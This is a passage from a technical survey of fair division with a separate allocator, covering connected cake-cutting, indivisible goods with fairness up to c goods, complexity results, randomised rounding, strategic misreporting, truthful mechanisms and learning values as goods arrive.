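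In the hall example, the best division gives club 1 two sessions, one before club 2's and one after. If each club can have only one session, club 1 has to go first, because in the other order no cut gives both clubs time they value at 10. Club 2 then needs the last 3 hours and 20 minutes, which include the whole evening, and the town's efficiency falls from 28.33 to 23.33.

Connectedness also fails the averaging test. If club 1 has the first half of the day and club 2 the second, both pieces are connected, and they remain so if the clubs swap. The average of these two divisions gives each club half of every minute, which is not a connected division. Therefore, no list of linear constraints on the shares can describe connected divisions.

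The allocator now has to make discrete choices. The main one is the order of the agents from left to right, and with step densities it must also choose the subinterval in which each cut falls. After that, every piece's value is linear in the positions of the cuts, and a small linear program finds the best positions under either fairness rule. With three agents and 20 subintervals, there are 6 orders and 210 ways to assign the two cuts to subintervals, so 1,260 small programs cover every case, whereas ten agents with the same subintervals would require about 25 trillion.

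### Finding the best order

Bei, Chen and colleagues, in *Optimal Proportional Cake Cutting with Connected Pieces*, studied how to find the highest total value under proportionality when u = v. They started with linear densities, a_i x + b_i. Putting agents with steeper densities further to the right can give a total far below the best. In their example, agent 1 has density x and agent 2 has density 2x + 10,000. Putting agent 2, whose density is steeper, on the right gives a total of about 2,931, compared with 7,071 for the other order. This is because agent 1 needs half of its own value, which takes up 71% of the cake if it is on the left but only 29% if it is on the right.

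The correct order places agents from left to right by increasing a_i/(a_i + 2b_i). The denominator is twice agent i's value for the whole cake, so this is the same as ordering agents by slope after scaling their total values to be equal. The ratio is 1 for agent 1 and about 0.0001 for agent 2.

Once the order is known, *dynamic programming* finds the cuts by building up the solution from left to right. Bei and colleagues divide the cake into K = 2n/ε equal subintervals, rounded up to a whole number, and keep each one whole. Let H(i, k) be the highest total from dividing the first k subintervals among the first i agents. Then

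H(i, k) = the largest value of H(i − 1, k′) + agent i's value for subintervals k′ + 1 to k,

over all k′ that give agent i at least 1 − ε of its proportional share. The result is within a factor of 1 − ε of the best total, and the running time grows in proportion to n³/ε². The approximation is unavoidable if the answer has to be rational, because of the cut at √2/2.

For step densities and a given order of agents, Bei and colleagues find an exact optimum in polynomial time. If two agents both have more than their proportional share and no cut between them is at a breakpoint, the allocator can shift these cuts so that one of the two gains, the other loses and everyone between them keeps the same value. The total changes at a constant rate, so the allocator can shift the cuts in a direction that doesn't lower it until a cut reaches a breakpoint or one of the two agents is down to its proportional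 share. Some optimal division therefore consists of blocks that begin and end at breakpoints, with at most one agent in each block getting more than its proportional share. The algorithm tries each agent in that role, which fixes all the cuts in the block. The argument also works for an allocator with its own step densities, since its efficiency also changes at a constant rate between breakpoints.

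Without a given order, the problem is NP-hard for step densities, even if every agent values only one subinterval and all totals are scaled to 1. If the totals are not scaled, it is NP-hard even to guarantee more than a fraction on the order of 1/√n of the best total. The proof uses the problem of splitting 2k numbers into two groups of k with equal sums.

1. Each number becomes an agent who needs that much length from a strip of cake. Another agent wants a short slot in the middle of the strip, which leaves two equal sides.
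2. If the numbers split equally, all the agents fit into the two sides.
3. If they don't, at least one agent has to take its share from a different region, which one very demanding agent values far more than anyone values anything else.
4. The proof uses 2k − 1 such strips, so these agents break the valuable region into 2k parts. The demanding agent can have only one of them, since its piece must be connected.

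There are n = 4k² agents, so the total falls to roughly 1/(2k) = 1/√n of what it would otherwise be. With 100 agents, that is about a tenth.

When the allocator has its own table, scaling the agents' values doesn't remove this obstacle, because the agents' totals can all be 1 while the allocator's densities still take the extreme values used in the proof.

Much of the difficulty comes from the fairness constraint. *Fair and Efficient Cake Division with Connected Pieces* (Arunachaleswaran, Barman and colleagues, 2019) drops it and gives a polynomial-time algorithm that reaches about half of the highest total for connected pieces, up from about an eighth in earlier work by Aumann and colleagues. The 2019 paper also proves that getting arbitrarily close to the optimum is NP-hard, even with scaled values. Bei and colleagues asked whether a constant fraction is achievable under proportionality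 when the values are scaled. That question may still be open, since *Connected EF1 Allocations Exist in Discrete Chore Cutting* (2026) cites only Bei and colleagues' paper on this problem.

With a moderate number of agents, an allocator can avoid trying every order by using a dynamic program from Aumann and colleagues, which keeps track of which agents already have a piece but not the order in which they got them. For ten agents, this means considering 1,024 sets of agents instead of 3,628,800 orders. Their version has no fairness constraint, but proportionality is easy to add because it can be checked for each agent when they get their piece. The program can also maximise the sum of the allocator's values instead of the agents'.

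Envy-freeness doesn't fit into such a scheme, because whether an agent is envious depends on pieces that the program hasn't cut yet. Goldberg and colleagues prove that with connected pieces, it is NP-hard to decide whether an envy-free division exists for a given order of agents. The problem is also NP-hard if, instead, a particular agent must have the leftmost piece, or one cut must be at a given point, for example because a road crosses the land.

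### When tastes line up from left to right

Sometimes the agents' tastes determine the order. Barman and Rathi (2020) study agents who can be numbered so that each ratio v_{i+1}(x)/v_i(x) never falls as x increases, which means agent i + 1 cares relatively more about the right-hand end than agent i does (*Fair Cake Division Under Monotone Likelihood Ratios*). Linear densities have this *monotone likelihood ratio property*, and so do bell curves of equal width centred on different points.

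Under this condition, any division can be rearranged so that each agent gets a connected piece, in numerical order, without lowering any agent's value for its own piece. If a later agent has an interval immediately to the left of an earlier agent's, the two can swap sides, and some new cut between them leaves both at least as well off. Repeating this puts all the intervals in order, so each agent's intervals join up. When u = v, requiring connected pieces therefore doesn't lower the best total under proportionality.

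Barman and Rathi also find connected envy-free divisions quickly, to any desired precision. Their method chooses the first cut, then places the second so that agent 1 is indifferent between the first two pieces, the third so that agent 2 is indifferent between the second and third pieces, and so on. Binary search then finds a first cut for which the last piece ends almost exactly at the end of the cake. Under the ratio condition, agents who don't envy their neighbours don't envy anyone else. Every connected envy-free division is then also Pareto optimal, even compared with divisions into scattered pieces.

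Barman and Rathi also maximise the agents' total value over connected divisions in polynomial time, but without a fairness constraint. Their results help a separate allocator much less, because swapping sides protects the agents' values but not the allocator's. The two clubs satisfy the ratio condition, since club 2's density is a third of club 1's before hour 5 and three times as high afterwards. If the town maximised the sum of the clubs' values, its best division would give each club a single five-hour session. When it maximises its own value instead, it loses 5 in value by insisting on one session each.

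## When the goods cannot be split

A house or a job usually has to go to one agent as a whole. The allocator's program must then also require every share to be 0 or 1, which rules out the equal split. If two agents want the same single good, for example, one of them gets nothing, so no allocation is proportional or envy-free.

There are eight ways to divide the inheritance without splitting anything, and two of them are fair. In both, child 1 gets the house and child 2 gets the farm. The division is worth 11 to the parent if child 1 also gets the savings, and 10 if child 2 does. The best fair division of whole goods is therefore worth 1 less than the best fair division that splits the farm. The company has no envy-free division of whole goods, because department 1 wants only good A and so must get it, but department 2 then envies department 1.

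### Fairness up to c goods

When goods cannot be split, the usual approach is to relax envy-freeness and proportionality by a fixed number of goods. Bu and colleagues use two standard definitions, where A_i is agent i's bundle and c is a whole number.

- An allocation is *envy-free up to c goods* if, for every two agents i and k, agent i would not envy agent k after ignoring at most c goods in k's bundle.
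- An allocation is *proportional up to c goods* if every agent i would have at least v_i(M)/n after adding at most c goods from other bundles to A_i.

Nobody actually gives up or receives these goods, which matter only for the comparison. With additive values, the first rule implies the second.

An allocation that is envy-free up to one good always exists, and the *round-robin* method finds one. Aziz, Freeman and colleagues describe this method in *Best of Both Worlds*. Agents take turns picking their favourite remaining good. An agent never envies one that picks after it. It also doesn't envy an agent that picks before it once that agent's first pick is set aside, because each of its own picks then comes before the other's next one.

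Proportionality up to one good can be a very weak guarantee. The parent's favourite allocation, which gives child 1 the whole inheritance, satisfies it. Child 2 gets nothing, but adding the farm would give them a value of 5, half of their total. The allocation isn't envy-free up to one good, because even without the farm, child 2 would envy child 1 for the house and the savings.

Here is the allocator's best efficiency in the two examples and in a third case with a single good. Two agents want the good equally, and the allocator values it at 1 if agent 1 has it and at 0 otherwise.

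| | Divisible goods, exact fairness | Whole goods, exact fairness | Whole goods, fairness up to one good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inheritance, proportional | 12 | 11 | 16 |
| Inheritance, envy-free | 12 | 11 | 11 |
| Departments, proportional | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Departments, envy-free | 15 | no solution | 16 |
| Single good, either rule | 0.5 | no solution | 1 |

The second column can never exceed the first, because requiring whole goods only removes allocations. The third column can exceed the first, because it also relaxes fairness. With the single good, exact fairness limits agent 1 to half, but agent 1 can have all of it if agent 2 must ignore one good when judging fairness. The optimum of the ordinary linear program is therefore not an upper bound on what the allocator can get under relaxed fairness.

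To get a valid upper bound, the allocator has to relax the linear program in the same way. Let z_ikj be the part of good j in agent k's bundle that agent i ignores. Envy-freeness up to c goods then becomes

Σ_j v_ij (x_ij − x_kj + z_ikj) ≥ 0, with 0 ≤ z_ikj ≤ x_kj and Σ_j z_ikj ≤ c.

If the shares are all 0 or 1, these constraints express the rule exactly, because agent i's best option is to ignore the c goods it values most. An integer-programming solver can then look for the best allocation. Allowing fractional shares gives a linear program whose optimum is at least as high as the best efficiency achievable with whole goods.

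### How hard it is to find the best allocation

An integer-programming solver may take too long on large problems. An algorithm guarantees a *factor* of r if its result is always worth at least 1/r of the optimum, so a factor of 1 means an exact solution. Bu and colleagues compare the factors that polynomial-time algorithms can guarantee with the factors that no such algorithm can beat unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. Their hardness results hold even for c = 1.

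| Agents | Fairness up to c goods | Agents' values | Factor no fast algorithm can beat | Factor a known algorithm achieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Envy-free | any | 2 | 2 |
| A fixed number, 3 or more | Envy-free | any | about √n | unknown |
| A fixed number | Envy-free | 0 or 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Any number | Envy-free | any, or only 0 or 1 | almost m | m |
| Any number | Proportional | any | 2 | none given |
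| Any number | Proportional | 0 or 1 | 1 | 1 |

"Almost m" means m^(1−ε) for any ε above 0, where m is the number of goods.

The proof for two agents uses the NP-hard *Partition* problem, which asks whether a list of numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. Suppose the numbers e_1, e_2, … add up to 1. The proof creates one good for each number, plus two more goods, P and Q.

| | Good for number e_k | P | Q |
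|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1's own value | e_k | 1 | 0 |
| Agent 2's own value | e_k | 0 | 1 |
| Allocator's value if agent 1 has it | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Allocator's value if agent 2 has it | 0 | 1 | 0 |

1. The allocator can get at most 2, and only by giving Q to agent 1 and P to agent 2, so that each agent holds the special good that is worthless to it.
2. Agent 1 then sees P in agent 2's bundle. P is worth at least as much to agent 1 as any other good, so agent 1 uses its one exemption to ignore it.
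3. To be free of envy, agent 1 therefore needs number goods whose sum is at least as large as the sum of agent 2's. By the same argument, agent 2 needs a sum at least as large as agent 1's, so the sums must be equal.
4. If the numbers split equally, the best efficiency is 2. Otherwise it is at most 1.

For example, the allocator gets 2 with the numbers 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, but at most 1 with 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. An algorithm that always achieved more than half of the best efficiency would have to find an allocation worth 2 whenever one existed, so it would solve Partition.

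A simple algorithm achieves the factor of 2. It ranks the goods by agent 1's values and pairs the first with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on. It then divides each pair between two bundles, adding the good that agent 2 prefers to the bundle that agent 2 values less so far.

Whichever bundle an agent receives, ignoring one good in the other bundle removes any envy. For agent 1, each good in one bundle is worth at least as much as the good from the next pair in the other bundle, so it is enough to ignore the other bundle's good from the first pair. For agent 2, the difference in value between the bundles is at most the value of a single good. The algorithm therefore has two acceptable allocations, which differ only in who gets which bundle. Their values to the allocator add up to the value of giving everything to agent 1 plus the value of giving everything to agent 2. No allocation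 is worth more than this sum, so the better of the two is worth at least half of the optimum.

For the inheritance, the algorithm pairs the house with the farm, and the savings with an empty place. One bundle contains the house and savings, and the other the farm. The parent can get 11 or 9 from these bundles, and 11 happens to be the best possible.

For many agents, Bu and colleagues prove hardness using the problem of finding the largest set of points in a network with no two connected. Each point becomes a good, and each connection becomes an agent who wants only the two goods at its ends. One extra agent wants nothing, and the allocator gains 1 for every good the extra agent gets. If the extra agent gets both goods that another agent wants, that other agent has nothing it wants and still envies the extra agent after ignoring one good. The allocator can therefore give the extra agent only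 goods whose points are not connected to each other. It is NP-hard even to come close to the size of the largest such set.

The matching algorithm finds the highest entry in the allocator's table, gives that good to the corresponding agent, and lets the agents divide the rest by round-robin, with that agent picking last in each round. No allocation of m goods can be worth more to the allocator than m times the highest entry. The hardness proof needs more agents than goods, so problems with many goods and few agents may be easier. Bu and colleagues leave open whether a factor proportional to the number of agents is achievable.

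Some of the hardness also comes from very precise values, since Partition is easy when the numbers are small integers. For a fixed number of agents with values of 0 or 1, Bu and colleagues solve the envy-free problem exactly with a dynamic program. It handles the goods one at a time and records the best efficiency for every possible set of differences in value between bundles.

### When the linear program gives whole goods anyway

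There is an important exception for proportionality. Suppose every agent either wants a good or doesn't, so that the agents' values are all 0 or 1, while the allocator's values can be anything. A manager might know only which shifts each worker is willing to take, for example. Let w_i be the number of goods agent i wants. An agent with whole goods is proportional up to c goods exactly when it gets at least w_i/n − c of the goods it wants. The number it gets is whole, so the allocator can round this requirement up:

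Σ_j v_ij x_ij ≥ ⌈w_i/n⌉ − c for every agent i,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. If two agents want the same four goods, each must get at least one of them when c = 1.

Bu and colleagues prove that the linear program with these constraints has an optimal solution in which every share is 0 or 1. The allocator can therefore solve the whole-goods problem exactly with an ordinary linear programming solver, as long as the solver is set to return a corner solution.

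The reason is a property of the matrix of coefficients, which has one row for each constraint and one column for each variable. The matrix is *totally unimodular* if every square block that remains after deleting rows and columns has determinant 0, 1 or −1. A corner is the solution of a square system of constraints that hold with equality, and Cramer's rule gives each of its coordinates as one determinant divided by another. If the right-hand sides are whole numbers, the numerator is a whole number and total unimodularity makes the denominator 1 or −1, so every coordinate is a whole number.

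The matrix has this property because each variable x_ij appears in only two constraints. It has coefficient 1 in the supply constraint for good j and coefficient 0 or 1 in the proportionality constraint for agent i. Any square block with a single entry has a determinant of 0 or 1, and for larger square blocks there are three cases.

1. If some column contains only zeros, the determinant is 0.
2. If some column has exactly one 1, the determinant equals that of a smaller block, up to its sign. Deleting the row and column of that 1 gives the smaller block, and the argument starts again.
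3. Otherwise every column has exactly two 1s, one in a supply row and one in a proportionality row. The sum of the supply rows then equals the sum of the proportionality rows, so the rows are not independent and the determinant is 0.

When c is at least 1, the equal split satisfies the constraints, so a solution exists. The same argument covers exact proportionality, where c = 0. The linear program then either has an optimal solution that splits no goods or has no solution. If it has no solution, no proportional allocation of whole goods exists.

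The exception doesn't extend much further. An agent's values can be 0 and 7 instead of 0 and 1, since the allocator can divide that agent's row by 7. But if an agent values one good at 1 and another at 2, no rescaling makes both coefficients 0 or 1, and the proof fails. Under envy-freeness, x_ij appears in agent i's constraint against every other agent and in every other agent's constraint against agent i. The envy-free problem is hard even with values of 0 and 1, so its matrix can't be totally unimodular in general unless P = NP.

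### Shares as probabilities

An allocator willing to hold a lottery can keep the original linear program and treat the shares as probabilities. Each agent's expected value then equals its value for the shares, so fairness and efficiency carry over in expectation. This depends on values being linear. As Caragiannis and colleagues point out, an agent who values half a good at less than half of the whole prefers the lottery, while an agent with diminishing returns prefers the certain share.

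In the inheritance example, only the farm needs a draw.

| Probability | Child 1 gets | Child 2 gets | Child 1's value | Child 2's value | Parent's efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | farm and house | savings | 9 | 2 | 15 |
| 0.6 | house | farm and savings | 5 | 7 | 10 |
| Average | | | 6.6 | 5 | 12 |

Neither child envies the other before the draw, but child 2 has a 40% chance of getting goods it values at 2 out of 10. That allocation isn't even envy-free up to one good.

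When several goods are shared, many lotteries give an agent the same chance of getting each good, so the allocator has some control over how bad the worst outcome can be. *Designing Random Allocation Mechanisms* (Budish, Che and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of two agents who both rank four goods in the order a, b, c, d and have a half share of each. A coin flip could decide who gets a and b and who gets c and d, or even who gets everything. But the allocator can also make sure that each agent gets one of the two best goods and one of the two worst. If the goods are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1 to both agents, the first lottery gives one agent 7 and the other 3, while the last always gives each agent at least 4.

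### Lotteries that limit the damage

Budish and colleagues turn this idea into a general method. For each agent, the allocator ranks the goods by that agent's values and computes, for every k, the sum Q_k of the agent's shares of its top k goods. In every draw, the number of these k goods that the agent gets must equal Q_k rounded down or up. In the example with four goods, Q_2 is 1, so each agent gets exactly one of the two best.

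Aziz and colleagues prove that if a draw gives an agent less than its expected value, the shortfall is less than the value of a single good that the agent had a chance of getting but missed.

1. Let v(k) be the agent's value for its k-th favourite good, with v(m+1) = 0, and let D_k be the number of its top k goods that it gets in the draw. The rounding rule keeps Q_k − D_k below 1.
2. The shortfall equals the sum of (v(k) − v(k+1)) × (Q_k − D_k) over all k.
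3. Let the agent's favourite among the goods it had a chance of getting but missed be number h in its ranking. Before h, the agent got at least its share of every good, so those terms are zero or negative.
4. The remaining terms add up to less than (v(h) − v(h+1)) + (v(h+1) − v(h+2)) + … = v(h).

Adding good h to the agent's bundle would therefore raise the agent's value above its expected value. If the shares are proportional, every possible outcome is proportional up to one good.

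The method keeps the given shares exactly, so it works for the shares that are best for the allocator. In *Online Appendices for Designing Random Allocation Mechanisms*, Budish, Che and colleagues (2012) prove this with total unimodularity. The constraints fall into two families, one for the agents' top-k lists and one for the supply of each good. For any two constraints in the same family, either they share no variables or one contains all the variables of the other. This makes the constraint matrix totally unimodular, so every corner of the region defined by the rounded constraints is an allocation of whole goods. The given shares lie in this region, so they are a weighted average of its corners, and the weights can serve as probabilities.

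Their algorithm finds a group of fractional shares that it can adjust together without violating a constraint. Starting from the same shares each time, it adjusts them in one direction and then in the opposite direction, stopping each time when a share or a total reaches a whole number. It chooses between the two results at random, with probabilities that preserve the original shares on average, and repeats the process until no fractions are left. Suppose agent 1 has 70% of one good and 30% of another, agent 2 has the rest, and each must get one good. Adjusting the shares in one direction gives agent 1 the first good, and adjusting them in the other gives it the second. The algorithm chooses these results with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3.

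Aziz and colleagues show the result for a larger case with two agents and four goods.

| | Good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3 | Good 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1's own value | 10 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Agent 2's own value | 2 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Agent 1's share | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Agent 2's share | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The lottery gives agent 1 goods 1 and 3 with probability 0.4, goods 1 and 4 with probability 0.2, and goods 2 and 4 with probability 0.4. Agent 2 gets the other two goods each time. Neither agent ever gets less than 8 out of 22. If the allocator drew each good separately, agent 1 would get nothing about 6% of the time.

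The allocator can also use this algorithm without randomness. At each step, the current efficiency is a weighted average of the efficiencies of the two results, so at least one result is no less efficient. If the allocator always continues with that one, it ends with an allocation of whole goods that is proportional up to one good and at least as efficient as the best proportional division of divisible goods. For the inheritance, this gives child 1 the farm and the house, for an efficiency of 15. The best proportional division of divisible goods is worth at least 1/n of the unconstrained optimum, so this method also guarantees at least 1/n of that optimum.

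The draw preserves envy-freeness less well. The rounding rule limits how far each agent falls below its own expected value, but another agent's bundle can turn out much better than expected. In the inheritance example, the farm is the only shared good, so only one lottery produces these shares, and its first outcome violates envy-freeness up to one good. Aziz and colleagues give a similar example in which the shares maximise the product of the agents' values. One agent has 5/6 of the good it wants most and nothing else, so it gets nothing with probability 1/6.

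Aziz and colleagues have a lottery that is envy-free before the draw and envy-free up to one good after it, but their method sets the shares itself. All agents "eat" their favourite remaining good at the same speed, and each agent's share of a good is the amount that agent eats. The lottery then gives each agent one good for each unit of time, chosen from the goods that agent ate in that period. An agent values its good from one period at least as much as anything another agent gets in a later period, so ignoring the other agent's first good removes any envy.

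This method uses only the agents' rankings, not the allocator's table. For the inheritance, child 1 eats the house while child 2 eats the farm, and they then share the savings equally. The parent's expected efficiency is 10.5, which is less than both the 12 expected from the parent's own shares and the 11 guaranteed by the best envy-free division of whole goods.

### Rounding a corner solution

At a corner of the feasible region only a few goods are split, so the allocator can give each of those goods whole to one agent. Bu and colleagues use this to find allocations that are fair by both the agents' values and the allocator's. They treat the u's as estimates of what the goods are worth to the agents.

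1. Divide the n agents into two groups of equal size, or as close to equal as possible. Let x_j be the fraction of good j that goes to the first group.
2. For every agent, write two linear constraints, one with its own values and one with the allocator's, that give its group a share of the total value in proportion to the group's size. Drop one of these 2n constraints and maximise the first group's value by that measure instead.
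3. Solve for a corner. By the same counting argument as for sharings, it splits at most one good for each fairness constraint, so at most 2n − 1 goods.
4. Give half of the split goods to each group, with any odd one going to the first group. By any of the 2n measures, a group loses at most n goods.
5. Divide each group's goods within the group in the same way, and continue until every group has one agent.

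A group of about n/2 agents that loses n goods loses about 2 goods per agent. There are about log₂ n rounds, and the final allocation is proportional up to 2⌈log₂ n⌉ goods under both tables.

For 100 agents this means 14 goods, which can be a very weak guarantee. If there are 1,000 goods of equal value, an agent's proportional share is only 10 goods, so the rule would allow an agent to receive nothing. The guarantee is useful only if there are many more than 14 goods per agent. The method also ignores the allocator's total efficiency, since its objective is only one group's value by one measure.

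For two agents, Bu and colleagues prove that some allocation is envy-free up to one good by both the agents' values and the allocator's, and they find it in polynomial time. They construct a ring of allocations, all acceptable for agent 1 by both sets of values. Agent 1's bundles in neighbouring allocations have at most one good in common, so agent 2's bundles in those allocations together contain all the goods except at most one. Therefore, by either set of values, if agent 2 has too little in one allocation, it has enough in the next. Because the ring has an odd number of allocations, agent 2 has too little in fewer than half of them by each set of values, so at least one allocation gives it enough by both.

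Bu and colleagues don't know whether such an allocation always exists when there are more agents, even if all values are 0 or 1. They searched for a counterexample by computer and didn't find one.

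## When agents' values are misreported or unknown

The linear program guarantees fairness only according to the values the allocator enters. Agents may report false values to get more, and sometimes the allocator has to divide the goods before anyone knows what they are worth or how much there will be.

### How a lie can pay

In the inheritance example, an honest child 2 gets the savings and 60% of the farm, which it values at 5. Suppose it reports these values instead:

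| Good | True value | Reported value | Parent's loss if child 2 gets it | Loss per reported unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 2 | 0.85 | 1 | 1.18 |
| Farm | 5 | 4.2 | 5 | 1.19 |
| House | 3 | 4.95 | 6 | 1.21 |

The parent still gives child 2 the savings first and then a share of the farm. But the savings now count for only 0.85 of the 5 that child 2 must get, so child 2 also needs 4.15/4.2 = 98.8% of the farm. Child 2's true value for this bundle is 6.94. The parent's efficiency falls from 12 to about 10.06, and child 1's value falls from 6.6 to 5.05.

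An agent can benefit by overstating the value of the good that the allocator is least willing to give up. Child 2 claims that the house makes up almost half of the inheritance's value, so the parent compensates Child 2 with nearly everything else.

The lie has to be precise. If child 2 overstates the house a little more and reports 4 for the farm, 5.2 for the house and 0.8 for the savings, giving child 2 a share of the house becomes the most efficient way to satisfy the child. Child 2 then gets 96% of the house and nothing else, which is worth only 2.88 by the child's true values.

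If an agent lies about its values, honest agents still receive what they were guaranteed, because each fairness constraint contains only one agent's values. The liar's gain comes from the allocator and from any value the honest agents would have received above their guarantees.

Under proportionality, an agent can multiply its value by almost n, the number of agents, by lying. Suppose agent 1 wants only good A and nine other agents want only good B. The allocator gains 1 if A goes to anyone but agent 1, and 20 if B goes to anyone but agent 1. If agent 1 is honest, it gets a tenth of A. If it reports values of 0.101 for A and 0.899 for B, it gets 99% of A. No agent can gain more than a factor of n by lying, because an honest agent gets at least 1/n of the value it places on all the goods together.

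Some rules that ignore the allocator's values are less vulnerable. *Incentive Analysis of Collusion in Fair Division* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) defines a rule's *incentive ratio* as the largest factor by which lying can raise an agent's value. For divisible goods, this ratio is 2 both for maximising the product of the agents' values and for the "eating" method from the previous section. If c agents lie together under the maximum product, one of them can multiply its value by up to c + 1 without harming the others in the group, but not all of them can more than double their values. Under the eating method, all of them can multiply their values by up to c + 1.

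### Truthful mechanisms

A *mechanism* is a rule that turns reports into a division. It is *truthful* if no agent can gain by lying, whatever the other agents report. The inheritance example shows that no truthful mechanism can always return the allocator's best fair division. That division is unique both for child 2's true values and for the false ones, so a mechanism that always returned it would let child 2 gain by lying. Cohler and colleagues, citing work by William Thomson, mention the same conflict between truthfulness and efficiency when efficiency is measured by the agents' total value.

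With a fixed list of divisible goods, the equal split is truthful and envy-free because it ignores the reports. This split is worth 10 to the parent. The worst-case price of fairness is n, so no fair mechanism can guarantee the allocator a larger fraction of its unconstrained optimum than the equal split does.

The parent can try to improve on this with a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Before hearing any values, the parent proposes that child 1 get the house and 35% of the farm, and child 2 the savings and 65% of the farm. If both children prefer this to the equal split, it takes effect. Otherwise they get the equal split. Neither child can gain by lying, because its answer only affects which of two fixed divisions is used. Here both children accept, with values of 6.4 and 5.25, and the parent's efficiency is 11.75. But the parent has to guess which terms both children will accept. Child 2 would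 refuse an offer with only 55% of the farm, and the parent's efficiency would then be 10.

Even the equal split is not truthful for a continuous resource, because the jumps in the agents' reported densities determine where one good ends and the next begins. An agent that hides a jump may therefore get the better part of a subinterval. Bu, Song and Tao (2021) proved in *On Existence of Truthful Fair Cake Cutting Mechanisms* that no deterministic mechanism is both truthful and proportional for step densities, even with two agents. This settled a question that had been open for about a decade.

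Their proof applies one hypothetical mechanism to six cases. Q1 to Q4 are quarters of the cake by length, labelled according to the mechanism's choices in cases 1 and 3. The table lists each agent's density on the four quarters, where 0 stands for a tiny positive number.

| Case | Agent 1's density | Agent 2's density | Agent 1 gets | Agent 2 gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | Q1, Q2 | Q3, Q4 |
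| 2 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | Q1, Q2 | Q3, Q4 |
| 3 | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | Q1, Q3 | Q2, Q4 |
| 4 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | Q1, Q3 | Q2, Q4 |
| 5 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 1, 1 | Q1, Q2 | Q3, Q4 |
| 6 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 1 | ? | ? |

Truthfulness and proportionality force the first five outcomes. In case 2, for example, agent 1 needs half of the cake's length, which leaves at most half for agent 2. Agent 2 could get Q3 and Q4 by reporting as in case 1, so truthfulness requires giving it a bundle at least as good. Q3 and Q4 together are the only such bundle that fits within half of the length.

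Case 6 has no possible outcome:

1. Agent 1 could report even values, as in case 5, and get all of Q1. It must therefore get almost all of Q1 when it is honest.
2. Agent 2 can get at most about half of Q3 and Q4 together. Otherwise, agent 2 in case 4 would gain by reporting its case 6 values.
3. That half is worth 1/4 to agent 2, but its proportional share is 3/8. It therefore needs about half of Q1 as well, which contradicts step 1.

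The impossibility holds even if the mechanism may discard cake or only has to give each agent 97.4% of its proportional share. Bu, Song and Tao leave the question open for much weaker guarantees. The impossibility also applies with a separate allocator, because the proof does not depend on what the mechanism maximises.

Truthful and envy-free mechanisms exist for some simpler valuations, such as piecewise uniform ones and step densities that all rise from left to right. For rising step densities, Bu, Song and Tao let the agents take turns. When k agents remain, the next one takes the leftmost 1/k of every remaining interval on which its own density is constant. Later agents value the right-hand parts at least as much per unit of length, so they don't envy earlier ones. According to *Truthful-in-Expectation Mechanism with Constant Maximin-Share Guarantee* (2026), which still lists the impossibility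 for deterministic mechanisms, randomised mechanisms can make honest reporting best for each agent in expectation and produce an envy-free division in every draw.

Most positive results about efficiency concern the agents' own values, so they don't guarantee anything about a separate allocator's value. *Better Strategyproof Mechanisms without Payments or Prior* (2016) gives a truthful mechanism for two agents that achieves at least 67.8% of their highest total value. *Mechanism Design for Fair Division* (2012) proves that no truthful mechanism can guarantee every agent more than half of the value it would get from the allocation that maximises the product of the agents' values. The mechanism in that paper discards part of the goods, and this loss works much like a payment.

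### Risky lies

Truthfulness is a demanding standard because it assumes a liar knows everything relevant. In *It's Not All Black and White*, Hartman, Segal-Halevi and Tao (2025) call a lie *safe* if it can never leave the liar worse off. They measure a mechanism's resistance to lying by how many other agents' reports an agent must know to have a safe and profitable lie.

Lying can leave child 2 worse off even if child 2 knows the parent's table. If child 1 valued the farm at 7, the house at 0 and the savings at 3, the same false report would give child 2 71% of the farm and 40% of the house, worth 4.78 to child 2, whereas an honest report would have guaranteed at least 5.

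For a continuous resource, Bu, Song and Tao designed an envy-free mechanism under which any lie that could benefit an agent could also leave it with less than its proportional share. The allocator's proportional program has the same property if the agents know neither the allocator's table nor each other's values. The allocator may lose least by giving a liar only the goods it has overstated most. The liar then gets at least 1/n of the total by its reported values but less than 1/n by its true values. An allocator that suspects its agents of lying therefore has good reason to keep its table secret.

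### Learning values while goods arrive

Even honest agents may not know their values. A newly opened food pantry can't say how useful each type of food will be until it has received some. *Honor Among Bandits* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2024) studies a food bank that must give away T items as they arrive. Each item belongs to one of m types, and an agent's values for items of the same type vary randomly around an average. The food bank learns an agent's value for an item only by giving that agent the item.

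The items are indivisible, so the share x_ij is the probability that agent i gets an item of type j. If the food bank knew the average values, it could find the best fair policy by solving the usual linear program with u = v, and use the same shares for every item. Its *regret* is the total value it loses relative to this policy by not knowing the averages. With high probability, the shares must be envy-free (or proportional) in expectation for every item, including the first.

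The algorithm has four steps:

1. Give each of the first T^(2/3) items to a random agent, with equal chances. This is fair whatever the values are.
2. Estimate each agent's average value for each type, and calculate a margin of error for every estimate.
3. Solve the linear program with the estimated values in the objective, but require the shares to be fair for every table of values within the margins of error.
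4. Use these shares for all remaining items.

The exponent 2/3 balances two losses. A first phase of E items loses value in proportion to E. The margins of error are then about 1/√E, and each later item loses about that much, for a total of about T/√E. The two losses are equal when E = T^(2/3). With a million items, the first phase takes 10,000, and the average loss per item is around 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

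Step 3 works because Procaccia and colleagues can always find a fair division that loses little total value and tolerates small errors. For proportionality, agents with more than their guarantee put part of their bundles into a common pot, which all agents then share equally. If the surplus is too small to fill the pot, the equal split must already be nearly optimal. The argument for envy-freeness is much longer, and its constant can grow exponentially with the number of agents.

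Without fairness constraints, a learner's regret can grow more slowly, as √T, and the learner doesn't need accurate values for options it rarely uses. Fairness constraints may make those values necessary, because whether an agent's bundle is fair also depends on how much the agent values what it doesn't get.

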